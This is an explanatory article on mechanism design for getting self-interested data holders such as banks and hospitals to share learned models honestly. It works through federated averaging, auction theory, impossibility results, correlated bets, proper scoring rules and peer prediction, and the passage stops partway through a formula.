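# Getting self-interested data holders to share learned models honestly

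## What is shared, who shares it and why honesty is not automatic

In collaborative learning, organisations train statistical models together while keeping their data separate and private. Hospitals, banks and AI developers would usually learn more from everybody's records than from their own alone. Privacy law and commercial secrecy often stop them from pooling their records, so engineers have built procedures for sharing what each party has learned instead. Most of these procedures assume that the parties tell the truth. Researchers have begun to study shared models without this assumption, using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties do best by being honest.

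Swift (2025), the member-owned cooperative that carries payment messages among more than 11,500 banks and other customers, reported a trial in which 13 financial institutions jointly trained a model to detect anomalous transactions. The model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Each institution trained locally, and according to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*, only the results of the training, not the data, went to a central server that Swift managed. The trial used ten million artificial transactions, which exposed no real customers. The banks therefore had little reason to send anything but their honest results, and the trial could not show what they would do if they had such a reason. Swift planned a further phase with real transactions, where such reasons exist.

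Each bank in this story is a data holder: a party with private data that decides for itself what to report to others. Its hypothesis is what it has learned from that data. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, define a hypothesis as the rule from inputs to labels that makes the fewest errors on the holder's own data, among all the rules the holder can consider. A hypothesis can also be a set of model parameters or a single estimated number. The server is the mediator, which collects the reports and returns something to the holders.

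### What a holder can send

A data holder can share its raw records, the parameters of the model it trained on them, or only that model's predictions on inputs everyone can see. Its choice determines how much the mediator can check.

A mediator that receives raw records can count them, look for duplicates and compare one holder's records with everyone else's, but it cannot compare them with the true distribution. If it already knew that distribution, it would have no need to pool data, as Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*. It therefore uses two-sample tests, which measure whether two sets of records look like draws from the same source. A holder can prepare for such a test by fabricating records that resemble real ones. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy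 (2023) describe a holder that collects a small dataset, fits a model to it and samples a much larger dataset from the model. An honest hospital with unusual patients, meanwhile, will look different from its peers, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish it from a dishonest one.

With parameters, the mediator receives a long list of numbers. It can measure how far the list lies from the other holders' lists, and if it owns some test cases with known answers it can run the model on them. It cannot see how many records stand behind the numbers, or whether there are any. (Parameters can also leak information about the data, which is one reason some holders prefer to send less.)

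A holder that shares predictions gives only its answers to a common set of questions. The mediator can score these answers if it knows the correct ones. Otherwise, it can only compare the holders' answers with one another. Liu and Wei study both cases and regard the second as more common in practice, because labelling takes a lot of work. The model itself stays hidden, which suits a holder that considers its design a trade secret, but the mediator then cannot tell whether the answers came from a trained model at all.

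### One round of each procedure

Federated learning is joint training in which holders send model updates to a mediator and keep their data. The name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, come from a Google team: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for mobile phones. With five banks in place of the phones, a round goes like this:

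1. The mediator sends the current model parameters, w, to the banks. (With millions of phones it would pick a random fraction of them.)
2. Each bank starts from w and makes a few training passes over its own records, nudging the parameters in whatever direction lowers the model's errors.
3. Bank k returns its new parameters, wₖ. The mediator also needs to know nₖ, the number of records behind them.
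4. The mediator takes the average of the returned parameters, weighting each bank by its share of all the records, nₖ/n. That average becomes the new w, and the next round begins.

Suppose one bank with 3,000 records moves a parameter to 0.60 and another with 1,000 records moves it to 0.40. The average, weighted by number of records, is 0.55. This averaging works only because the banks start each round from the same parameter values. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, and the result performed badly. When the two models had started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either of them.

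The weights depend on nₖ, which each bank reports itself. Because the records never leave the bank, the mediator has to trust that number unless it has some other way to audit it, and a bank that overstates it gains influence over the common model. McMahan and colleagues did not try to solve this problem, and they listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical issues outside the scope of their work.

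In prediction sharing, participants share their models' predictions instead of their parameters. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), each participant designs its own model and trains it first on a public labelled dataset, then on its private data. In each round that follows, participants compute class scores on the public examples, which measure how strongly their models favour each possible answer, and send them to a server. The server averages the scores and sends the result back. Each participant trains its model to match the average more closely, then trains for a few passes on its private data to retain what is particular to that data. In image recognition tests with ten participants, each using a different network, test accuracy was on average about 20% higher than participants could reach alone and a few per cent lower than pooling all their data would have given.

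Participants can send even less by reporting only their final answer for each public example, without scores, as in *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023). The server takes a majority vote, and each participant retrains on its own data plus the public examples with the winning labels. In one of the paper's image tests, with 10,000 public examples, a round took about 12.2 kilobytes of communication, compared with about 2.6 megabytes for federated averaging, and accuracy was nearly the same (0.82 against 0.83). Since nobody averages parameters, a participant can use decision trees or any other kind of model.

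Voting also changes the effect of a lie. With five voters and two possible labels, one false vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, whereas a false number always shifts an average. But the privacy analysis by Abourayya and colleagues assumes honest clients and considers only the threat from a curious server, so it gives no reason to expect sincere votes.

### Five holders and one number

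The gain from sharing and the damage from misreporting are easiest to see when the hypothesis is a single number. Suppose five holders each have 20 independent samples from the same source, with variance 100, and each wants to estimate the mean. The expected squared error of a sample average is the variance divided by the number of samples, so a holder working alone gets 100/20 = 5. If all five report their averages honestly and the mediator averages those, the result uses all 100 samples and the error falls to 100/100 = 1.

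Computing a pooled mean through a mediator is the simplest form of federated learning. If the mediator starts a one-parameter model at 0 and each holder computes how the squared error on its own samples changes with the parameter, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the parameter exactly to the pooled mean. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) uses this correspondence to treat mean estimation as a special case of training by gradient steps. Theorems about estimating a mean are therefore the simplest theorems about sharing hypotheses. Most of the clean results are for this case, and they may not hold for a neural network with millions of parameters.

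Now let one of the five misreport. It can withhold, which means keeping something back. It can degrade its report by adding noise or bias. Or it can fabricate, inventing data or results. The error formula gives the cost to the other four, provided they take the mediator's average as it comes:

| What the fifth holder does | Expected squared error for the other four |
|---|---|
| Reports the average of its 20 samples | 1.0 |
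| Withholds 15 samples and admits to sending only 5 | 1.18 |
| Withholds 15 samples but passes off the average of 5 as an average of 20 | 1.6 |
| Collects 5 samples, fits a normal curve around their mean and reports the average of 20 invented ones | 1.8 |
| Degrades its true average with random noise of standard deviation 10 | 5.0 |

An admitted shortfall does little harm, because the mediator can give the report less weight. Most of the damage comes from the false claim about what the number is based on. In the last row, the other four holders do only as well as they would have alone. The holder that added the noise still gets an error of 1, because it knows what it added and can replace its false report with the true one in the common average.

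The mediator also cannot easily tell one kind of misreport from another. An average of 5 samples is exactly as unreliable as an average of 20 with a moderate amount of noise added, so Dorner and colleagues interpret added noise, up to a point, as hiding a random part of the data.

### Why a holder would misreport

The simplest motive for cheating is to save effort. Chen and colleagues define a holder's loss as its squared error plus the cost of collecting its samples. If each sample costs 0.25 in the same units, a holder working alone would choose to collect 20, for a total loss of 5 + 5 = 10. If five such holders pool their samples honestly, each holder's error falls to 1 while its collection cost stays at 5, for a total of 6. But a holder that collects nothing and still receives the other four's 80 samples loses only 100/80 = 1.25. This is free-riding, which means taking the pooled model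 while contributing little or nothing. Rejecting holders that submit too few samples does not solve the problem, because they can invent samples at no cost.

A holder may instead want to pull the common model towards its own cases. Suppose the true figure is 12 for one bank's customers and 10 for those of the other four. Honest reports would average 10.4, which is too low for that bank, but it can raise the average to 12 by reporting 20. It would do this without wanting to harm the others, and after doing its full share of the work.

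Some data holders protect the privacy of the people in their records by adding noise to what they send. Others add noise because they gain when their competitors do badly. A bank may accept a worse shared model if its competitors then miss more fraud, and a shop may accept one if its rivals then recommend the wrong products. The noise can be identical in both cases, so the recipient cannot infer the motive from the report alone.

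Security researchers usually assume that the sender of a false update is an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, and they study how much damage the system can survive. Motives matter more here because a rule can change what a self-interested data holder stands to gain, though it can do little about an attacker's wish to cause harm.

### What it takes for honesty to pay

A mechanism is the announced rule that turns reports into shared models, payments or both. It is incentive compatible, or truthful, if no holder gains by reporting anything other than what it believes. This definition has a weaker and a stronger version. In both, tᵢ is what holder i learned, rᵢ is any report it might send, t₋ᵢ and r₋ᵢ are what all the others learned and reported, and S is holder i's reward.

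In the stronger version honesty is a dominant strategy, best whatever the others do:

S(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ S(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) for every rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ.

The weaker version asks only that honesty be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. If all the others are honest, then honesty is best on average, given what holder i believes about the things they have learned:

E[S(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[S(rᵢ, t₋ᵢ)] for every rᵢ.

Liu and Wei adopt this condition. The difference matters in practice because a mediator without access to the truth has to judge each report against the others. If four banks all invent their results from the same template, the fifth bank's honest report looks wrong, and a guarantee in equilibrium does not cover that case. What counts as a report also matters. Chen and colleagues let a holder choose how much data to collect, what to submit and how to use whatever comes back, so their version of the inequality has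 to rule out laziness as well as lying.

A truthful mechanism also needs holders to join. Individual rationality requires that no holder expect to do worse by joining than by staying out, so in the five-holder example with costs, a mechanism must leave each holder with a loss of no more than 10. Budget balance requires that the payments among participants add up without outside money. One scheme from Dorner and colleagues charges each holder in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average report, then divides each charge equally among the other holders. The payments therefore sum to zero, and when everyone is honest, each holder also expects to pay nothing on balance.

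Fair rewards and an incentive to be honest are separate properties, and a scheme can have one without the other. In *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a host that sees only predictions on public data. They prove that its payments balance, that rewards follow contributions, and that joining lowers a party's accuracy by at most a small margin, but they do not prove that a party does best by sending its real predictions. Conversely, *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that existing schemes that give parties an incentive to submit honestly may fail to reward the more valuable contributor.

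Honesty alone is easy to arrange. If a mediator gives everyone the same reward whatever they send, no lie can gain anything, so even the dominant-strategy inequality holds, but nobody has a reason to collect data. If it rewards the quantity submitted, it gets plenty of data, some of it invented. Clinton and colleagues identify the difficulty as achieving both honesty and data collection, which takes a reward that rises with the amount of genuine data but not with fake data.

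## What auction theory proves when one holder's knowledge sets another's value

Auction theorists first studied how to reward honesty in a simpler setting. A seller wants to know what an item is worth to each buyer, but a buyer that must pay its own bid gains by understating its value. In the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

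Suppose a mediator auctions an exclusive licence to a fraud model. The licence is worth 30 to one bank, and the highest rival bid is 22. The bank wins with any bid above 22 and pays 22. If it bids below 22, it misses out on a profit of 8. If the licence were worth only 18 to the bank, a bid of 25 would win it at a loss of 4. Since the bank's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, bidding the true value is best whatever the others do.

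The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any choice among options. Each party reports what every option is worth to it. The mediator picks the option with the highest total and charges party i for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment of i = (the most the others could have had without i) − (what the others get from the chosen option).

Suppose the mediator can train one common model, either for card fraud or for transfer fraud. Bank 1 values the card model at 30, banks 2 and 3 value the transfer model at 20 and 5, and each bank values the other model at zero. The mediator chooses the card model because its total value is 30, against 25 for the transfer model. Bank 1 pays 25, because the other banks would have had 25 without it and now get nothing. After this payment, bank 1's payoff equals the total value to all three banks minus a figure it cannot influence.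 Bank 1 therefore wants the mediator to choose the option with the highest true total, and it can bring this about by reporting honestly.

The mediator needs only the reported values and never sees data, models or predictions. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1999, published in 2001) that honesty is a dominant strategy no matter how many things each party privately knows. They add that VCG payments cannot, in general, both balance the budget and leave every party willing to join.

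### Why the payment fails for a shared model

VCG relies on each party knowing its own value, but the recipient of a shared model often doesn't know what the model is worth to it. Suppose A has trained a model, and only A knows whether its accuracy is 0.6 or 0.9. B would gain 100 × (accuracy − 0.5) from using it, which is 10 or 40. A loses 20 by sharing. Together they gain 20 if the accuracy is 0.9 and lose 10 if it is 0.6, so A should share the model only if its accuracy is 0.9.

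VCG would pay A the value its participation brings to B. But B does not know whether that value is 10 or 40, so the mediator must infer it from A's report. If A has the 0.6 model and reports 0.9, the mediator pays it 40 and A keeps 40 − 20 = 20. An honest report would have earned A nothing, because the mediator would have told it not to share. Economists call such values interdependent, because what an outcome is worth to one party depends on what another party privately knows.

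A flat price for sharing removes A's reason to lie only if the mediator knows A's cost. If that cost is 20, a price of exactly 20 means A neither gains nor loses by sharing, so it might as well tell the truth. Suppose instead that the cost is also private and could lie anywhere between 10 and 40. Accuracy does not affect what A earns, so at any given cost A ranks the mediator's offers the same way whether its model is good or poor. Its choice can depend on the model's quality only when it is exactly indifferent between offers, and a flat price makes it indifferent at only one cost. For nearly every cost, then, the mediator has to treat good and poor models alike.

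Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that no mechanism is both efficient and truthful when a party holds information that matters to others but not to itself and the best decision depends on that information. This holds for any number of parties and options, even if truthfulness is required only in the weaker Bayes–Nash sense. It also holds however much outside money a sponsor adds.

### How far the impossibility reaches

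The main theorem of Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) addresses whether holders will be honest when they care how good their own models are, as they usually do. Suppose a bank knows how much its data would improve a shared card model (the card number) and how much they would improve a shared transfer model (the transfer number). The bank gains the card number if the mediator trains the card model, and the transfer number if the mediator trains the transfer model. The other banks together gain twice the card number if the card model is trained, and nothing if the transfer model is.

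The bank does not care which model the mediator trains if its numbers are 1 and 1, or if they are 5 and 5. A truthful mechanism must give the card model the same chance in both cases, because the bank's preference between the models is the same. Yet everyone together gains 3 from the card model and 1 from the transfer model when the numbers are 1 and 1, and 15 and 5 when they are 5 and 5. An efficient mediator, weighing these gains against what the other banks report, would choose the card model more often when the numbers are 5 and 5.

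Honesty and efficiency are compatible only under what Jehiel and Moldovanu call a congruence condition. Let aₖ be the weight of a holder's information about option k in its own payoff, and Aₖ its weight in the payoffs of everyone together. For any two options k and m that the mediator might choose, the condition is

aₖ / aₘ = Aₖ / Aₘ.

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3. The condition holds when values are private or when each holder's information is worth the same to everybody. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence, and even a tiny change in the weights breaks it.

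The theorem assumes that the holders' signals (what they privately know) are statistically independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu regard as their most restrictive assumption. It also concerns perfect efficiency and does not measure how much efficiency a good compromise would lose. They leave finding the best achievable mechanism as a difficult open problem.

The condition is easier to meet when each holder's private information is a single number. Equality is then no longer required, and only the rankings have to match. As a holder's number rises, the options that become more attractive to the holder must also be the ones that become more attractive to everyone together. Suppose sharing the good model costs A 15 and sharing the poor one costs 20. A price of 17 attracts only the good model. But if the good model costs A 25, because A gives up a bigger lead over B, and the poor one costs 15,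 any price that attracts the good model also attracts the poor one.

Even where the rankings match, honesty is only an equilibrium. According to *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019), the generalised Vickrey auctions for such cases can have many inefficient equilibria besides the honest one. A single number also seldom describes what a holder knows. A hospital, for example, may know how accurate its model is, which patients it fails on, and what sharing it would cost.

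Bayes–Nash honesty depends on what holders believe about one another, and a mediator may not know those beliefs. Ex post equilibrium is a stronger standard, in which honesty is best for each holder whatever the others know, as long as they report it truthfully. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains why a mediator cannot also make honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best even when others lie. In the paper's auctions, one bidder's lie can cause the auctioneer to overcharge another.

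*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer‐ter‐Vehn and colleagues, 2006) showed that when values are interdependent, payments are possible and signals have several dimensions, generically the only deterministic rules with an honest ex post equilibrium are constant. The mediator has to make the same decision whatever the holders report. This theorem excludes every other deterministic rule, whereas the theorem of 2001 excludes only efficient ones.

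Here "generically" covers settings in which parties care about what others receive, but Sushil Bikhchandani showed that useful rules can exist for private goods, where each party cares only about its own allocation. Hospitals in different countries might come close to that case, unlike banks competing for the same customers.

### Paying after the gains appear

The impossibility results assume that the mediator settles all payments before anyone has seen what the shared model is worth. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) drops this assumption. In its mechanism, the holders first report what they know, and the mediator makes its decision. The holders then observe and report their own gains, and the mediator settles payments only after this second report.

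In the example, A reports 0.9 and hands its model over. B uses it and reports a gain. The mediator pays A that gain, whatever A's first report implied. If the true accuracy is 0.6, A receives 10 after spending 20, so it loses 10 by lying. If the true accuracy is 0.9, A receives 40 and makes a profit of 20. A's payoff is now the true joint gain, so A wants to share exactly when sharing is worthwhile. The mediator needs to see only reports of realised gains, not the data or the model.

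B's second report is a weak point. B's own payment must not depend on the gain it reports, or B would report zero. But this leaves B with no reason to tell the truth, and if B competes with A, it can hurt A by reporting that the model was useless, without losing anything itself. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) identifies this indifference as a limitation and presents a mechanism for repeated decisions in which holders strictly prefer honesty and do not lose by taking part.

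The payments also don't balance. By the same rule, B pays A's cost of 20. When A shares the good model, A and B each end up with 20, although sharing created only 20 in total. The mediator has to supply the other 20 or recover it through entry fees, which may keep holders away. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one buyer and one seller in which this kind of mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees voluntary trade.

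Later settlement suits markets in which the outcome soon becomes clear. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026) applies it to participants that do not yet know their exact costs. They first report a probability distribution over their costs, then the actual cost once they know it. Reporting the actual cost honestly is a dominant strategy, while reporting the distribution honestly is an equilibrium. The gain from a fraud model is harder to establish, because a bank may wait months to learn which payments were fraudulent and never sees how many it would have caught without the model.

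### Betting on a correlated signal

Another way out is to drop the assumption that holders' signals are independent. Suppose C has trained a similar model on data from the same source. Each result is either good or poor, and C's matches A's with probability p > 1/2, whichever result A has. The mediator adds a bet to A's payment. A receives k(1 − p) if its report matches C's and pays kp if it does not.

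If both are honest, the bet costs A nothing on average:

p × k(1 − p) − (1 − p) × kp = 0.

If A reports the opposite of what it knows, its report matches C's only with probability 1 − p, and its average result is

(1 − p) × k(1 − p) − p × kp = −k(2p − 1).

To deter a lie that would gain g, the mediator therefore needs k to be at least g/(2p − 1). In the example, A gains 20 by passing off a poor model as a good one. The smallest sufficient bets are:

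| Probability of a match, p | k | A wins on a match | A loses on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 490 | 510 |

The stakes of the bet grow without limit as p approaches one half, and at one half no bet works. The mediator sees only the two reports, and C's must be honest, so the guarantee holds only in equilibrium. Peer prediction also pays for reports according to their correlation with other reports. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, by Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, says that Crémer and McLean's 1985 result works with any external signal correlated with a bidder's value. The mediator could therefore use a rough test of its own in place of C's report, if A let it see the model or some predictions.

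Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) used such bets to show that a seller can often learn every bidder's value and charge so much that bidders gain nothing on average. The result requires a finite number of bidder types, where a type is everything a bidder privately knows, and it requires that no type's beliefs about the other bidders be a weighted average of other types' beliefs. A plane then separates each type's beliefs from the rest, and the seller can use that plane to construct a suitable bet, as *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains. McAfee and Reny (1992) proved an approximate version for infinitely many types, in which the seller can make each bidder's gain as small as the seller likes.

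*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) describes the same construction as a menu of contracts, one for each type of bidder. On average, a bidder pays exactly what it stands to gain if it chooses the contract meant for its type, and at least as much if it chooses any other. It therefore chooses its own contract, which reveals what it knows.

Few economists expect real sellers to manage this, partly because a holder that stands to gain 20 may have to risk 510, as the table shows, and a small hospital could go bankrupt or refuse to pay. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Robert with proving that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. Even an honest A loses 510 almost half the time at p = 0.51, and only a holder indifferent to risk would accept that for an average of zero.

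The mediator also has to know p. If it builds the bet on p and the true probability is q, an honest holder's average result is k(q − p). If the mediator overestimates the probability by 0.02, the honest holder loses 20 on average at k = 1,000, as much as the lie would have gained, and 0.5 at k = 25. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that the auctioneer can estimate what it needs from samples of past values, at least when there are finitely many possible distributions, but the bidders still have to know the distribution exactly.

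A deeper objection is that bets can distinguish two bidders only if the bidders hold different beliefs about the others. If A's cost of sharing might be 20 or 30 and has no bearing on what C will report, no bet on C's report can reveal it. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) show in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that full extraction generically fails once the range of possible situations is wide enough to include such cases.

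This objection matters less when the aim is honest sharing and the mediator does not need to capture the whole gain. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) combines a bet, which draws out the information that matters to others, with VCG. Buyers first report their signals and receive rewards that favour honesty. The mediator then publishes what the signals jointly imply about the state of the world, without revealing who reported what. Each buyer can now work out its own values, so the mediator can run an ordinary VCG mechanism.

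McLean and Postlewaite showed that small extra payments can restore honesty when each party is informationally small, meaning that its signal adds little to what the others' signals already reveal. The formula for k is consistent with this, since a holder that can barely change the mediator's estimate has little to gain from lying. Twenty hospitals with similar patients might each be informationally small, but a holder that alone knows whether its model works would not be.

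### Mechanisms built for machine learning

Research on shared models has mostly avoided the impossibility theorems by limiting the lies a holder can tell, or by measuring what a holder would otherwise report. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) takes the first approach, assuming that a holder can contribute less data than it has but cannot pass off its data as more or better than they are. The paper compares the holder to a runner, who can hold back but cannot run faster than her best.

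They need this restriction because, if holders could fake better data, every truthful mechanism would have to leave all holders equally well off. Otherwise, a holder with poor data would send the same report as one with good data and use the model it received in return.

Their payment rule charges each holder its full gain from joining, as estimated from the data it reports. Suppose a bank earns 100 times the accuracy of the model it uses, and its rivals' models do not affect its earnings. Its own data give an accuracy of 0.60 and the common model reaches 0.80, so an honest bank pays 80 − 60 = 20 and keeps 60. If it hides half its data, the data it reports give an accuracy of only 0.55, and the common model falls to, say, 0.78. The bank then pays 78 − 55 = 23 and keeps 55. If it instead used the model trained on all its own data, it would still pay 23 and keep only 60 − 23 = 37. Hiding data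 raises the bank's payment because it makes the bank appear to gain more from the common model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that this rule is truthful whenever a holder's payoff is the sum of a part that rises with the quality of its own model and a part that depends on its rivals' models. No rule that holders would willingly join collects more revenue. However, an honest holder ends up no better or worse off than if it had stayed out, so the platform keeps the entire gain from joining. When one holder's improvement harms the others, the platform may have to pay some holders to join, and in a slowly growing market there may be no mechanism that is truthful, efficient, voluntary and free of losses.

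The platform in this scheme uses a secure protocol to validate the amount of useful data each holder has, rather than relying on the holder's own report. The theorem depends on that check. Fabricated records would violate the central assumption unless the protocol identified them as worthless.

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025), where DSIC stands for dominant-strategy incentive compatible, describes an auction in which the mediator gives each dataset a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as cleanliness, diversity, novelty and the availability of labels. The mediator then selects providers by weighing the value of the selected data against the payments. It has to inspect the data to compute the scores, and a clean, varied dataset can still be false.

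*Incentivizing Data Collaboration* (2025) assumes that only the holder can observe the quality of its data. The platform has beliefs about the holders' data and chooses the rule that best serves both accuracy and its own revenue. Under the optimal rule, a holder whose reported quality exceeds its individual threshold receives the learned estimate, at a price that depends on how relevant the other holders' data are to it. The rule resembles a second-price auction because a holder's report determines whether it gets the estimate, while the price depends on other holders' information. The paper derives the exact rule for estimating a mean from normally distributed data.

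The paper then lets holders improve their data at a cost before they report. One holder's effort makes effort more worthwhile for the others, which reduces free-riding. But several equilibria can exist, from low effort to high, so the holders could still settle on a low-effort one.

An auction can base its charges on measured performance instead of a disputed report. *Performance-Based Pricing for Federated Learning via Auction* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) considers one seller with plenty of data and several buyers with little. Each buyer knows how much it would earn from one extra point of accuracy, but cannot know how many points the seller's data will add until somebody trains a model. So buyers bid a price per point, each buyer trains one model with the seller by federated learning, and a test measures the improvement.

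Suppose a single licence is for sale in a second-price version of the auction. One buyer bids 10 per point and gains 4 points, for a total of 40. Another bids 12 per point and gains 2.5 points, for a total of 30. The first buyer wins because its total is higher, and it pays the second buyer's total of 30, or 7.5 per point. Search engines rank advertisements in a similar way, by multiplying the bid by the expected click rate.

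In the example of A and B, such a test would expose the 0.6 model before B paid for it. Neither side has to show the other its raw data, but both have to trust the result, and Li and colleagues stress that buyers cannot leave the test to the seller alone. Their truthfulness conditions concern the buyers' bids and assume that buyers do not collude and that each knows what a point of accuracy is worth to it.

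A model is tested on past cases, but a buyer earns money only from using it on new ones. A model that gains 4 points in the test may gain only 2 in practice, and the winning buyer then earns 20 from a licence that cost 30. Li and colleagues derive how much this gap can reduce the buyers' gains, the seller's profit and the total value created. Their experiments use two real datasets with synthetic bids, so they check the calculations but not how actual buyers would behave.

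## Paying for a hypothesis by its score

In an auction, holders report what a model is worth to them. A mediator can do without those reports by giving every holder's model the same test cases and paying for the answers. How the mediator judges the answers depends on whether it already knows the correct ones.

### Scoring against known answers

Suppose the mediator has a file of past payments and knows which were fraudulent. Each bank's model gives every payment a probability of fraud. If the mediator charges a bank for the distance between its report and the truth, counting fraud as 1 and a legitimate payment as 0, the bank does best by rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1. For example, if a bank believes that a payment is fraudulent with probability 0.3, reporting 0.3 costs it 0.42 on average, while reporting 0 costs it only 0.30.

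Squaring the distance removes the problem. If the bank believes p and reports r, its average charge is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The bank cannot change the first part, and the second is smallest when r = p. With p = 0.3, the average penalty is now 0.21 for the honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 0. A payment with this property is called a proper scoring rule. It is made once the truth is known, and it is highest on average for an honest prediction. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the quadratic rule and the logarithmic rule as the two common examples. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability the holder gave to what happened, so it penalizes a confident mistake very heavily.

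Machine learning engineers use the same formulas as loss functions, which measure the error a model is trained to reduce. Liu and Wei prove that a mediator can elicit the best possible classifier by charging holders almost any standard classification loss. Few holders have the best possible classifier, though. A bank's model is the best it could find within one family of models, under whatever loss it chose for training. If the bank trained its model to miss as little fraud as possible and the mediator counts every error equally, the bank may earn more by submitting a model other than the one it believes in.

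The test cases also have to stay secret. *Optimal Mechanisms for Machine Learning* (Ajallooeian, 2013) keeps them private because developers could otherwise submit models fitted to them. Even a secret test set can distort reports if holders know how it is biased. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) points out that a biased test set may lead holders to bias their data towards it, which makes the data less useful for other purposes.

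### A market in improvements

Paying every holder for its own score gets expensive when ten holders submit much the same model. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, pay only for improvements to a common hypothesis:

1. The mediator posts a starting hypothesis, w₀.
2. A participant replaces the current hypothesis, wₜ, with its own version, wₜ₊₁, and leaves a deposit. Others can then do the same.
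3. When the market closes, the mediator reveals the test data, X, and settles with each participant.

If L(w; X) is the loss of hypothesis w on the test data, a participant's profit is

L(wₜ; X) − L(wₜ₊₁; X).

Somebody else supplied the hypothesis in the first term, so the participant cannot change that term. It therefore earns the most on average by posting the hypothesis it expects to have the lowest loss. The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson's prediction markets, in which each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score and collects its own.

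Suppose the starting hypothesis turns out to have a loss of 400. The first bank brings it down to 300, the second makes a mistake and raises it to 330, and the third lowers it to 250. They earn 100, −30 and 80. The intermediate losses cancel when the mediator adds up the profits:

(400 − 300) + (300 − 330) + (330 − 250) = 400 − 250 = 150.

The mediator pays only for the total improvement, however many participants trade, and it can work out in advance the most it could owe. In one of Abernethy and Frongillo's examples, participants fit a linear regression to labels between −1 and 1, the loss is α/2 times the average squared error, and the starting hypothesis predicts 0 everywhere. The starting hypothesis then has a loss of at most α/2, and no hypothesis can have a loss below zero, so the mediator owes at most α/2 and can choose α to fit its budget.

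The deposits stop a participant from walking away after making the hypothesis worse. They also insure the mediator. If it pays out exactly what a better hypothesis saves it, it ends up in the same position however the market goes, because the participants' losses cover the damage from a bad result. If it pays out half, it keeps half of any gain and bears half of any damage. (Some holders will not want to stake money at all, so the mediator can give the first few a free voucher, at its own expense.)

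Abernethy and Frongillo contrast their market with the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for improving film recommendations by 10%. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, a 20% improvement would have earned no more than the million, and competitors had good reason to hide their methods from one another. In the market, every improvement earns something, and participants have to build on one another's work because the current hypothesis is public.

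Because the basic version is public, it doesn't suit a bank that wants to keep its model secret. In another version, participants bet only on the answers to the test cases, so they reveal predictions but no parameters. This version also lets the mediator save on labelling, because it can collect predictions for a large batch, check a small random sample and base payments on that sample alone. Participants don't know which cases it will check, so they have a reason to predict all of them well.

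The incentive guarantee covers one trade at a time. A participant that expects to trade again could mislead the others and later earn money by correcting their resulting mistakes.

### Scoring holders against one another

Often no one has labelled any test cases, so the mediator has to use peer prediction, which scores the reports against one another. The original method, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, reuses the proper scoring rule. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) explains that the mediator uses A's report to predict B's, then scores the prediction once B has reported. If A is honest, the mediator makes the same prediction A would have made, so honesty earns A the most on average. But the mediator must know in advance how the two reports are correlated, as it had to know the probability of a match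 in the bets of Crémer and McLean.

A hypothesis makes this easier because it can be run on thousands of inputs, enough for the mediator to estimate how often two holders' predictions agree and how often they would agree by chance. Liu and Wei build on a method of this kind, Correlated Agreement. The mediator needs only unlabelled inputs and each holder's predictions on them.

It cannot simply pay for agreement, because then all the banks could call every payment honest and collect the maximum. Correlated Agreement therefore subtracts the agreement that luck would produce. For holders i and j with hypotheses fᵢ and fⱼ, it starts from a table with one row and one column for each possible label:

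Δ(k, l) = P(fᵢ = k and fⱼ = l) − P(fᵢ = k) × P(fⱼ = l).

An entry is positive if the two answers occur together more often than they would by chance. Let Sgn be 1 for a positive entry and 0 otherwise. To score holder i's answer on input x, the mediator picks two other inputs at random, y and z, and pays

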